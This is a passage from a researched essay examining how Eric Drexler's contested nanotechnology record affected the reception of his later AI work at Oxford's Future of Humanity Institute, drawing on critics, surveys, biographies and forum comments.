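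Becker's new evidence is an interview with Fraser Stoddart, a chemist who shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for work on artificial molecular machines. Stoddart told him that it "just makes no sense" to extrapolate from a car or a bicycle down to molecules, and that "It's never going to work". Becker explains that heat keeps everything at that scale in constant motion, and that single molecules behave differently from the bulk materials people know.

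Stoddart's opinion should count for more than Smalley's, because he built molecular machines himself. But Drexler had calculated the effects of thermal motion in *Nanosystems*, and nothing Becker quotes from Stoddart addresses those calculations. The interview is stronger evidence about Drexler's reputation. Some twenty years after the letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, a leading specialist still rejected the approach outright, and Becker's popular book passed his verdict on to a new generation of readers as part of an argument about AI.

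Becker's general complaint about Kurzweil is that exponential trends always end. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start. Becker doubts that an AI could keep designing better successors at an ever faster rate. He also describes the multiplication of Drexler's assemblers as a case of "the inexorable mathematics of exponential growth". A reader of the chapter could easily conclude that the ideas about nanotechnology and AI rest on the same mistake.

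But Becker never mentions *Reframing Superintelligence* in the chapter. He describes FHI as a place where researchers regularly studied the Singularity, without saying that Drexler worked there. He attacks the idea of AI as a machine that designs its own successor, which Drexler also thought was the wrong way to picture AI.

One of Becker's arguments does apply to Drexler's report. Drexler expected AI tools to speed up AI research, but if new ideas keep getting harder to find, part of that speed-up will only offset the added difficulty. The chip industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold over 43 years, doubling it roughly every ten years, to maintain a steady pace. AI research will therefore accelerate only if AI adds effort faster than the problems get harder. This is a good objection, but it doesn't depend on Drexler's history with nanotechnology.

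Becker's case for treating the two technologies alike has also weakened since he made it. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another "AI winter", a long period of stalled progress, might be "just around the corner". AI agents have since taken on part of OpenAI's research work, while nobody can point to similar progress on assemblers. Even if both forecasts came from the same tradition, the failure of the nanotechnology forecast was a poor guide to the AI forecast.

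The political scientist Henry Farrell compared hopes for AI with alchemy in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), his review of Becker's book for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II spent his realm's money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone, and Farrell thinks artificial general intelligence now has the same role as the stone. He republished the review in October 2026 as *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*.

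Farrell names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge, but not Drexler, as the people who created the shared vision of what AI might do. Farrell also distinguishes the myths about AI from AI as a working technology, such as the systems that simulate protein folding and weather. Drexler's report is partly about the working technology, because he began with how people develop AI systems and what tasks they give them. Farrell's comparison would count against Drexler mainly because of the people he associated with.

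### Jones on Drexler and on transhumanism

Jones, who knows Drexler personally and has criticised his science for about two decades, explained why scientists distrusted the man as well as the proposal. *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011) called Drexler "an enormously polarising figure" whom many technology enthusiasts admired and many mainstream scientists increasingly distrusted. Drexler had a doctorate from MIT but had never become part of any of the relevant scientific communities, and his popular writing relied for its credibility on technical work that hardly anyone had checked in detail. His followers included accomplished computer scientists and rich software entrepreneurs, but he also had close links with cryonics and with transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. Some popular histories of nanotechnology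 all but leave him out, which Jones considers a serious mistake.

Several of these reasons have nothing to do with chemistry, so they could also have applied to Drexler's work on AI. Joining FHI would not have reassured anyone who disliked his associations, because its director, Nick Bostrom, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and had been active on the Extropians' mailing list. But the admirers of Drexler whom Jones lists worked in computing, and they were the most likely readers of a report on AI. Jones's account therefore suggests that chemists and physicists would distrust the report, while people who built software would give it a fair hearing. The known responses fit what his account suggests about people who built software. What it suggests about chemists and physicists remains untested, because they had little reason to review a report on AI.

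Jones also saw nanotechnology and AI merge into one set of hopes. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, his review of Becker on his blog Soft Machines, he recalls speaking at a Foresight Institute weekend in San Francisco in 2005, where he met Drexler, Ralph Merkle and other prominent transhumanists. Most people there believed that Drexler's nanotechnology would soon bring material abundance and an end to disease and old age, and that intelligent machines would merge with humanity or surpass it. The audience included dot-com millionaires, senior figures from the defence world and the occasional congressman. Jones thinks Becker is describing the same world twenty years later, with far more money and power.

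This is the best evidence that critics had a reason to treat the two subjects as one tradition, since it comes from someone who was present and whose hosts treated him cordially. Jones had already grouped them. His 2016 e-book *Against Transhumanism*, which he introduced in a blog post (Jones, in *Transhumanism*), collects his pieces on molecular nanotechnology, copying minds into computers and the origins of transhumanism.

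Jones nevertheless separates Drexler from the transhumanist movement. He writes that the US scientific establishment "marginalised, even derided" Drexler as the federal programme got under way, and he thinks this was unfair. He credits Drexler with seeing early that living cells prove complex nanoscale machines are possible, but concludes that he was "interestingly wrong". He does not discuss the AI report. He wants readers to reject transhumanism, and Drexler's argument for task-focused services does not depend on the transhumanist hope of living forever.

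In *The slow road to digital matter*, on Soft Machines, Jones compares progress in AI and molecular nanotechnology. In 2005 Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025 and superhuman AI by 2029. Jones writes that nobody can doubt the huge progress in AI, whereas Drexler's vision "remains largely unrealised". Drexler's supporters often blame a conservative establishment for this. Jones disagrees, arguing that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to make a scientific career and that quarrels among Americans did not constrain researchers in Europe or China. He thinks Drexler and his followers underestimated the practical difficulties and drew the wrong lessons from biology.

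If Jones is right about the cause, readers have more reason to doubt Drexler's judgment, because politics cannot explain the delay. But his argument also makes lasting stigma less likely at Oxford, where Drexler wrote his AI report. Jones, who works in Britain, recalls that the debate over molecular nanotechnology was "much less heated" outside the United States.

### Signs of exclusion

One first-hand recollection suggests that Drexler faced exclusion as well as hostile opinion. Someone who attended a 2003 conference on the implications of nanotechnology wrote about a decade later that the organisers had wanted Drexler there, but their academic funders had kept him off the agenda. If this is accurate, institutions used their funding to keep him out of a discussion about the consequences of an idea he had made famous. Some of the pressure against him would also have been hidden from the public,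 since a conference programme doesn't show who was kept off it.

The recollection has limits. The writer learned of the decision secondhand and named neither the conference nor the funders. The recollection also concerns nanotechnology, in the year when the quarrel with Smalley was at its height. Other organisers took a different view, including those who asked Drexler to open a session in Smalley's place.

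There is no similar account from his years in AI. By 2018 Drexler had spoken about his model at AI companies and to the Bay Area rationalists, a community that debates reasoning and the risks of AI. Those invitations are evidence against a general exclusion, but an editor or conference organiser could still have passed over his AI work because of his name and would have had no reason to record it.

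That gap doesn't justify assuming stigma. Becker, for example, was writing about Kurzweil's use of the older claims, which is a simpler explanation for why he didn't mention the report. The report was also long and dense, and many specialist reports get little attention outside their field.

### Nanotechnology as a warning about AI

Some writers use Drexler's nanotechnology as a precedent for present-day fears and hopes about AI. Aeon's *Techno-pipe dreams* compares the grey goo of the late 1990s with "superintelligent AI" today, and calls grey goo a golem, the creature of Jewish legend that escapes its maker's control. The newsletter essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* compares the two booms and attributes the assembler's appeal to a promise of "mastery" over matter that real nanotechnology did not deliver. It considers the Drexler–Smalley exchange the clearest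 sign of this mismatch.

Comparisons like these could have hurt Drexler indirectly. A reader who knew him as the source of the nanotechnology scare might assume that he was now promoting one about AI, when his report disputed the standard story of a superintelligent agent taking over. In one online discussion, a participant appears to have made a similar mistake by treating Drexler's views on AI as the same as Yudkowsky's. Another replied that Drexler was more moderate, and pointed out that many section titles in the FHI report were rebuttals of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The mistake may have come from Drexler's history with nanotechnology, or simply from his job at Bostrom's institute.

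People concerned about AI risk sometimes described a hostile AI using molecular machines to kill people, and they worried that nanotechnology would make them look foolish. In *For FAI*, a discussion on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, users considered whether molecular nanotechnology was "putting our best foot forward" for friendly AI, meaning AI that is safe for humanity. One commenter wrote that cryonicists had bet their futures on a "fantasy technology" that outsiders now saw as an apocalyptic religion. The commenter also said that Drexler apparently wanted to "reboot his reputation with a new book", and that someone should remind people of his unkept promises from the 1980s.

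This comment is the clearest example of personal discredit among the people most likely to read Drexler on AI, but it is one person's opinion, and the complaint was about ageing and cryonics. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* raised a more specific worry about credibility, that listeners who searched for an advocate's exotic nanobots and found nothing would assume the advocate had made them up. Yet the same review called Drexler's thesis "an impressive first theoretical pass" at the problem, given the computers of 1991. A reviewer could therefore think nanobots a bad argument for AI risk and still respect Drexler for analysing them first. Drexler's case for AI services does not rely on nanobots.

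Forum users have drawn opposite lessons from this history. One wrote that Drexler and Yudkowsky had greatly overestimated the impact of molecular nanotechnology, which is a reason to discount forecasters. Another passed on the theory that materials scientists had trashed the original field to win its grant money, and wondered whether rivals could sabotage AI research in the same way. Someone who held that theory would blame Drexler's rejection more on his opponents than on his judgment.

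### Drexler's remark of 2018

Drexler told a London audience of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, that nanotechnology and advanced AI had changed places as subjects one could talk about. Drexler called this a shift in the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming unreasonable.

The dates do not fit well with one possible reading of the remark, that disrepute had passed from AI to nanotechnology. For several years neither subject was quite respectable. By 2006 Drexler was already complaining that molecular manufacturing had been taboo in the United States for a decade, but superintelligent AI had not yet gained acceptance. Becker counts Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, who published a long paper on the Singularity in 2010, among the first philosophers to take the idea seriously.

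The reputations of the two subjects also changed for different reasons. Molecular manufacturing lost standing because of a public quarrel and a decision in Congress, and nobody built a working assembler that might have restored its reputation. AI gained standing largely because the systems started to work. Drexler made a related point in the same talk, saying that people once had to reason about advanced AI in the abstract but could now look at how developers were building it. Calling the change a fashion ignores this difference in evidence.

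Drexler made the remark as an invited speaker on the subject that had become acceptable. If his name alone had been enough to discredit an idea, changing the subject would not have helped him. But the effective altruists, the rationalists and the AI companies had not opposed him in the nanotechnology dispute. He did not say how chemists or federal science officials would have received the same talk.

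## The view that the history gave the AI work authority

Many of the people who heard Drexler speak about AI worried about existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential. Much of their work involves reasoning about technologies that nobody has built, which Drexler had been doing since the late 1970s. He had promoted a technology, warned of its dangers and then redesigned it to avoid one of them. Few people had more experience to offer anyone hoping to do the same for AI.

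The quarrel with Smalley need not have counted against Drexler with this audience, because they did not take rejection by established scientists as proof of error. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that many of the institute's topics "once elicited sneers of derision" and became acceptable some years later. He lists credentials and "mainstream acceptance" among the things FHI played down. People who thought this way could see Drexler as a pioneer whom a cautious establishment had treated badly, and could add that even Smalley had thanked Drexler for inspiring his work. None of them seems to have written that the quarrel raised their opinion of Drexler, so this part of the case is inference.

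### Nanotechnology in the 2008 survey

Bostrom was writing as early as 2001 that nanotechnology and machine intelligence could threaten humanity's long-term future, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter about FHI. In July 2008 FHI held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. Bostrom told EarthSky, a science news outlet, that the new dangers came from technologies "such as advanced nanotechnology and superintelligent machines". On the last day Yudkowsky spoke about AI, and then Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix (Drexler's co-author on the 2004 paper about safe manufacturing) spoke about molecular manufacturing.

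Participants also filled in an informal survey, giving their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers, including these:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
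| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The typical respondent thought nanotechnology weapons as likely as superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity, and more than twice as likely to kill a million people. Less than five years earlier, Smalley had told the readers of a chemists' magazine that Drexler's machines could not work. Anyone who gave these weapons a 25 per cent chance of killing a million people by 2100 must have thought it at least that likely that they would exist by then. Some respondents may have had a looser idea of "molecular nanotech" than Drexler's, but they clearly did not consider the question settled.

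They also agreed with Drexler that weapons were a greater danger than accidents, and rated extinction from weapons ten times as likely as extinction from an accident. Many newspapers had left his view out of their reports on his 2004 paper, but this audience either knew it or had reached the same conclusion.

Some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding technologies such as nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the right people developed them first. The second view resembled Drexler's warning to Smalley about "unilateral disarmament".

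Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. This could have inflated the nanotechnology figures in particular, since a chemist who thought assemblers impossible might have skipped the question. They also mentioned the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and the conference included a talk on the dangers of molecular manufacturing. The survey did not ask about Drexler, so although he was the main source of the idea, it does not show whether people who feared the technology trusted him.

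### How Drexler came to Oxford

In 2011 Oxford gave Drexler a place as an expert on nanotechnology. That year the university's Martin School set up a programme on the impacts of future technology, with Bostrom as director, and Drexler joined as an academic visitor. On 10 November he gave the programme's first public lecture, on what physics can show about the potential of nanotechnology. His biography in the Martin School's announcement of the lecture, *Inaugural Lecture* (2011), covers only his nanotechnology work and leaves out both AI and the dispute with Smalley.

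Drexler's audience included professors of condensed matter physics, nanotechnology and biochemistry, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The next technological revolution?* (2011). Afterwards they discussed with him how engineers might build atomically precise machinery. Their American counterparts had dismissed him. The school was reporting on its own event and quoted nobody's verdict, so the professors' attendance shows only that they thought he was worth hearing. Their interest fits Jones's recollection that the argument over molecular nanotechnology was less heated outside the United States.

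None of the institutions that took Drexler in seems to have published its reasons. The closest thing to an explanation is Sandberg's description of him as "the father of nanotechnology and a pioneer of exploratory engineering", who contributed to FHI's thinking about technology in general as well as molecular manufacturing. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted staff with "brainpower especially" and the ability to work in areas that had no clear method yet. Ough calls Drexler an early hire, though he arrived six years after FHI opened. Ough also calls Drexler an Extropian, like Bostrom and Sandberg, so a shared background could explain the invitation as well as his record does.

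Exploratory engineering is the strongest link between Drexler's nanotechnology work and his welcome at FHI. It means using accepted physics and engineering to work out what a technology could do if built. The result is a lower bound, because the calculation is for a cautious design and a better one may exist. *Nanosystems* is a book-length example. Smalley had not accepted calculations of this kind as an answer, and chemists found them the least convincing feature of Drexler's work. FHI accepted and wanted them, and it used the same approach on other questions, including how far an alien civilisation could spread through the universe. Sandberg is a friendly witness, though, and he warns that his history is not unbiased.

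The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also consulted Drexler about nanotechnology. In October 2014 Nick Beckstead asked him about atomically precise manufacturing and what donors might do about it (Coefficient Giving, *Eric Drexler, Academic Visitor*, 2014). A January 2015 interview, in which Dario Amodei took part, covered whether the technology was feasible, how long it might take and how to reduce its risks (Coefficient Giving, *Eric Drexler, Academic Visitor*, 2015). Open Philanthropy considered feasibility an open question and thought Drexler was worth asking about it. It later became FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. But this was a small community, and Beckstead wrote a report with Bostrom and others at FHI in 2014, the year he interviewed Drexler.

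### From nanotechnology to AI at FHI

Drexler's title changed as the subject of his work changed. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, he was still an academic visitor in January 2015, and the programme's grant ended that year. In January 2016 he was a senior visiting fellow and shared a platform with a co-director of Oxford's nanotechnology programme, according to the school's *Nanotechnology* (2016). He then became a senior research fellow at FHI, in a post attached to an initiative on AI and machine learning.

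His AI work may have earned him this post, or FHI may have had money for AI by then and little for anything else. Sandberg recalls that senior appointments from disciplines outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange", so someone at FHI may have gone to some trouble to keep an engineer. Drexler joked in 2018 that his card had "philosophy" on it, so Oxford must officially consider him a philosopher.

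By 2016 Drexler was working on both AI and nanotechnology. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, the opening section on AI safety includes his model of how AI could automate its own development, which he had presented to research groups in California. An international workshop he helped lead at Cambridge on atomically precise manufacturing appears much further down, under "Technical trends and other research". Eight years after the survey had put nanotechnology weapons level with AI, molecular manufacturing was a minor topic even at FHI. His history in nanotechnology probably helped him more in getting to the institute than it did once he was there.

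Drexler also worked on a problem that had little to do with nanotechnology or AI. In 2018 he, Sandberg and Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI and a founder of effective altruism, posted a paper called "Dissolving the Fermi paradox". The paradox is that people see no sign of other civilisations even though the galaxy has so many stars.

Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses, such as how often life begins and becomes intelligent. This hides how uncertain the guesses are. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that life starts easily, which would give the galaxy 1,000 other civilisations, and a nine-in-ten chance that it almost never starts, which would give none. The average is 100, but the galaxy is probably empty apart from us. Sandberg summarises the paper as finding that scientists know so little about these quantities that they can hardly rule out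 a very empty universe, even if they start from optimistic assumptions.

In 2021 Drexler, Sandberg and two colleagues published a related paper in the journal *Astrobiology*, arguing from the timing of major steps in evolution that intelligent life is rare. Drexler's reputation evidently did not stop a scientific journal from publishing him on a subject far from assemblers. The papers also show that colleagues at FHI trusted his reasoning enough to publish with him. But a reader could judge both papers without knowing about nanotechnology, so the papers support the view that his history mattered little at least as well as the view that it gave him authority.

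### How organisations introduce him

Before his AI work became known, Drexler's biographies focused on nanotechnology. *K. Eric Drexler*, in the online magazine of ideas Edge, calls him the pioneer of a "still-theoretical field" and chief technical adviser to Nanorex, a company that made software for designing molecular machines. Hachette Book Group's *K. Eric Drexler*, written while he was at Bostrom's programme, says he "developed, named, and popularized" the concept of nanotechnology, although Taniguchi had used the word first.

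Organisations concerned with AI kept nanotechnology in their descriptions of Drexler. The effective altruism movement's website introduces him as "best known as a pioneering nanotechnology researcher" before turning to his AI research. The wiki entry on him in the movement's online forum likewise mentions atomically precise manufacturing before AI risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as a team at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), lists him as an affiliate and describes his current work as covering "prospects in AI and molecular nanotechnology". Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also lists him as an affiliate and calls his manufacturing work "foundational". The website that commemorates FHI includes *Radical Abundance*, his 2013 book on nanotechnology, among the institute's own books.

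These organisations mentioned Drexler's nanotechnology work, which they could have left out if they found it embarrassing. This is the best written evidence that people in the field regarded his past as a credential. The pages don't mention Smalley, but that is much weaker evidence, since hosts rarely mention a guest's old quarrels.

Drexler introduces himself differently in his *AI Prospects* biography. He begins with his post at RAND Europe, where he studies the geopolitical effects of advanced AI, and then mentions FHI and *Reframing Superintelligence*. He also lists advisory roles at GovAI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank that works on managing the risks of AI powerful enough to transform society.

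The second paragraph of Drexler's biography describes his earlier career as "molecular systems engineering". It cites his 1981 paper, his doctoral research and a technology roadmap that he led for the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, with support from several US national laboratories. The roadmap shows that American institutions did not shut him out entirely. The biography does not use the words "nanotechnology", "assembler" or "atomically precise manufacturing". Drexler may have left out "nanotechnology" from habit, since he had given up the word long before. But he also leaves out the newer term, and emphasises the work that universities and laboratories had backed. He seems to have thought that this would serve him better with readers interested in AI policy.

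Drexler was also careful in his 2018 talk to effective altruists, a friendly audience. He opened by saying that Marvin Minsky had chaired his doctoral committee, which connected him to AI itself. When discussing the enormous productive capacity that AI might bring, he mentioned "physics-limited production technology" and added that it was outside the range of acceptable discussion. This sounds like molecular manufacturing, but he did not name it. If nanotechnology gave him authority with these listeners, he made little use of it.

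The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, now lists AI for science and safety among its fields. In 2023 it held a workshop in Oxford with FHI on whole brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain's working structure in software. The institute's move into AI shows how far the two communities overlapped, and some people who cared about AI safety would have known Drexler's name through Foresight. Yet its page *Eric Drexler* introduces him as the engineer "best known for introducing molecular nanotechnology", and the recordings it lists include talks on nanotechnology that he gave in 2024.

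### Authority outside the circle

Much of the evidence for Drexler's authority comes from people who knew him or one another. Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the admiring guide to Drexler's AI essays, ran FHI's programme for young researchers, and Sandberg was Drexler's colleague and co-author.

Machine-learning researchers were harder to impress. Sandberg recalls that many of them doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI responded by publishing at their conferences. In 2016, for example, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented a method for interrupting a learning system without its learning from the interruptions. Drexler issued his model as an institute report and explained it in talks. The report had no theorem or experiment, and a reputation for careful thought about nanotechnology would not have made up for that with readers who expected one.

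Drexler did get a hearing at DeepMind. In the 2018 talk, he recalled that Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, had commented there on the odd assumption of "superintelligence without common sense" in many AI scenarios. But by 2016, researchers from FHI and DeepMind were meeting every week, and the two groups held monthly seminars on AI safety. Drexler could have been invited through these links regardless of what he had done before 2011.

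Little evidence suggests that Drexler had special authority with officials. Sandberg names eight FHI members whom the UK parliament invited to present their work, and Drexler is not among them. His post at RAND Europe is better evidence of standing beyond the circle, because governments use its research. But he describes that job in terms of AI and had already published his main AI report, so we can't tell from the post whether his nanotechnology work alone would have given him that standing.

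Oxford's name may have done more for the 2019 report's reception than Drexler's history did. The cover named the university and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), five years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller. FHI had less standing within Oxford than the university's name may have suggested to outsiders. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said that the philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world", according to Ough's magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. An academic from another department told Ough, speaking of FHI, that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it".

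The institute's name is hard to separate from Drexler's past, which helped him get into the institute. He came to Oxford as an expert on nanotechnology, and Bostrom's programme had him speak about it publicly. A reader who trusted the AI report because it came from Bostrom's institute was probably relying indirectly on Bostrom's good opinion of Drexler's nanotechnology work.

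## Where the three views disagree and what the evidence shows

The view that Drexler's past made his AI work seem marginal is based mostly on what chemists and physicists said about him, while the view that it gave him authority is based on the people who invited him to Oxford and later employed him there. The two groups were mostly different people, so both views could be right.

### Different readers

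The case for lasting damage is strongest among chemists. Rudy Baum, who had introduced the 2003 letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, reviewed Drexler's 2013 book on nanotechnology, *Radical Abundance*, in the same magazine under the title "Delusions of Grandeur" and complained of "magical thinking". But Barbara Kiser, in *Nature*, praised Drexler's explanation of the subject while noting large technical and political obstacles. Neither review was about AI. Baum's review makes it likely that some chemists would have distrusted *Reframing Superintelligence* on seeing Drexler's name, but it doesn't show that any did.

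Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, described a more general lesson that scholars took from the Drexler–Smalley debate (Beckstead 2014, *A conversation with Miles Brundage*). He said that many people in "responsible innovation", a field that tries to bring social and ethical concerns into research, saw the debate as a cautionary tale against focusing on technology in the distant future. They worked on nearer problems, such as nanoparticles. He guessed that most of them had either never heard of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) or grouped it with other long-range forecasting, including "visioneering", a historian's term for work like Drexler's. He said they had little interest in an intelligence explosion and tended to treat predictions of catastrophe as something for sociologists to explain.

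This comes closest to a documented link between the nanotechnology dispute and a cool reception for the kind of work Drexler did on AI. Some of these scholars had influence, since Brundage credited people in the area with helping to shape the 2003 Act. But they objected to a whole style of work, so their objection would have applied to Bostrom as much as to Drexler. The evidence is also one student's account, from five years before the report.

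Among people working on AI safety, the history seems to have helped Drexler get a hearing, and readers then argued with him about AI. One commenter on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Cotton-Barratt's guide, had recommended Drexler's work the night before to someone trying to control AI by dividing up its tasks. The commenter also said that one of Drexler's essays had changed their thinking about AI's existential risk more than anything since ChatGPT.

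Machine-learning researchers' response to Drexler's AI work fits the view that the nanotechnology disputes mattered little, because their doubts about AI safety research gave them a separate reason to be wary of it. Among policy bodies, RAND Europe employs Drexler, so his past did not disqualify him there, but his job is weak evidence of how much that past helped him.

### Who brought up nanotechnology

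Reviews, guides and biographies offer a more direct test, because their authors either mentioned the earlier work or left it out. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, written in 2017 from an early version of the report, found his perspective "somewhat unusual" and thought his ideas had some merit, but held that people should be much more uncertain about AI than his texts suggested. The assessment does not cite his assembler forecasts, though someone who held them against him could have done so here.

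The other document, a comment on Cotton-Barratt's guide, does cite those forecasts. The commenter asked why anyone should care about Drexler's predictions now when his earlier ones had gone so badly, and worried that this record had not reduced his authority "in these sort of circles".

| Document | Mentions nanotechnology? | For or against Drexler? |
|---|---|---|
| *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety* | Not in its assessment | Neither |
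| Ngo's comments on the report | Yes | Neither; used to explain how he thinks |
| Alexander's review | No | Neither |
| Cotton-Barratt's guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* | No | Neither |
| Reader's comment on that guide | Yes | Against |
| Becker's chapter on the Singularity | Yes | Against, but does not discuss the AI report |
| Effective altruism website, *Eric Drexler* | Yes | For |
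| Forethought's biography | Yes | For |
| Centre for the Governance of AI's biography | Yes | Mildly for |
| Drexler's biography in *AI Prospects* | As "molecular systems engineering" | For |

Biographies of Drexler mention nanotechnology because they cover his career, but most people who assessed his arguments about AI left it out. Ngo included it but did not count it against him. This favours the view that the nanotechnology disputes mattered little, at least to readers who reached his arguments.

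Ten documents are too few to support percentages, and most come from one community. The organisations in the table had chosen to associate with Drexler and had good reason to present him well. Cotton-Barratt's silence on nanotechnology is as hard to interpret as Alexander's, since a guide might leave it out to avoid putting newcomers off.

The hostile comment is the only item in the table that cites the nanotechnology record as a reason not to read Drexler on AI. It shows that some readers did make the connection. But the commenter complained that others in the same community did not make it, and objected to Drexler's inaccuracy rather than to the embarrassment of associating with him.

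Other readers simply found Drexler's writing on AI hard to understand. On LessWrong, where *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* also appeared, a commenter called one of the *AI Prospects* essays "pretty seriously unreadable" and said that it relied on big metaphors and explained no mechanisms. Bayesian Investor's *QNR Prospects* (2022), a review of a later AI paper by Drexler, opens with a warning that the reviewer was pushing the limits of their understanding.

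Chemists had made a similar complaint about assemblers, but the similarity does not show that the nanotechnology dispute damaged the reception of the AI work. Drexler reasons about what a whole class of systems could do and often leaves the details for later, so readers who want those details may dislike both bodies of work even if they have never heard of his dispute with Smalley.

### A failed forecast or an untested proposal

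The commenter's case against Drexler depended on an evaluation of 30-year forecasts that seven futurists made in 1995. The commenter said that Drexler came last, having predicted that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers, that people could revive the cryonically frozen and copy minds into computers, and that much of the economy would lie outside the solar system. The last prediction is so extreme that the commenter may have misreported it, but a forecast of assemblers by 2026 would be plainly wrong.

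Cotton-Barratt replied that if all the predictions came true within the next 30 years, Drexler would have been off by a factor of two, which would be "mostly a win for him". The commenter offered to eat a hat if more than one of them came true in that time. Cotton-Barratt's defence is too generous, since a forecast that can miss by 30 years and still count as a success is of little use for planning. Another reader pointed out that Drexler had correctly predicted in 1986 that a global hypertext system would exist within a decade, and said that he had since almost entirely stopped predicting dates.

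Missing a date does not show that the machinery cannot work. The first step in Drexler's 1981 plan, designing new proteins, has succeeded. In 2003 David Baker's group in Seattle designed a protein with a shape unlike any known in nature. Accurate prediction of how most natural proteins fold came only in about 2020, with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind. Drexler was right that design could come before prediction, though Baker's success came more from computing and databases of known structures than from any plan for assemblers.

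General-purpose AI can now do some of this design work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. About 11 per cent of the designs (35 of 322) bound to their targets, compared with 19 per cent in the original paper on the specialised tool RFdiffusion. A second round called for new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 designs worked.

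This result extends the protein design Drexler proposed in 1981, but the general model did work that readers of his 2019 AI report would have expected from a specialised one. Specialised models still contributed to the first round, so the division of labour he described has not disappeared.

Progress on the machines has been slower. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Bernard Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing and making molecular machines. Sauvage linked ring-shaped molecules like a chain, Stoddart threaded a ring onto a molecular axle it could move along, and Feringa made a motor that turns in one direction under ultraviolet light. None of these machines positions reactive molecules to build something else. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made one that does this to a limited extent. Its ring travels along an axle and joins amino acids in a fixed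 order, but each amino acid took about twelve hours, far longer than a ribosome needs.

Researchers have also carried out mechanosynthesis one atom at a time. In 2017 a group at the University of Alberta used an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip, to bond a single hydrogen atom to a chosen silicon atom. The reaction worked, as Drexler had said such reactions could. But the group made only one kind of bond, at a few degrees above absolute zero, with an instrument vastly larger than its product. Smalley's question about how many such reactions would work remains open.

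Nobody has built a nanofactory or completed a design for one. *Drexler's Nanotech Software* describes the launch of MSEP.one, a free program for designing molecular machinery. Drexler hopes that volunteers will use it to build up a library of parts, from which someone could eventually design a whole factory in enough detail to answer critics. This is modest progress for the more than thirty years since *Nanosystems* was published. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) also found that the technology is at an early stage, with no unified discipline behind it and many older, speculative papers in its literature.

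### What Open Philanthropy concluded

Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) is the most useful outside assessment for judging Drexler's reputation, because Open Philanthropy also became a major funder of AI safety. The report was a "shallow investigation" to help decide whether the subject deserved more work. Beckstead prepared it mainly by interviewing Drexler, Chris Phoenix, Richard Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, an MIT scientist who advised Open Philanthropy.

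Beckstead reported that there was no scientific consensus on whether the technology was feasible even in principle. He knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation, and none of his interviewees suggested that the letters between Drexler and Smalley had settled the matter. They generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible. However, Moriarty expected it to work only for a limited range of materials, and Jones had doubts about the step from protein-like machines to hard, dry ones, though he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

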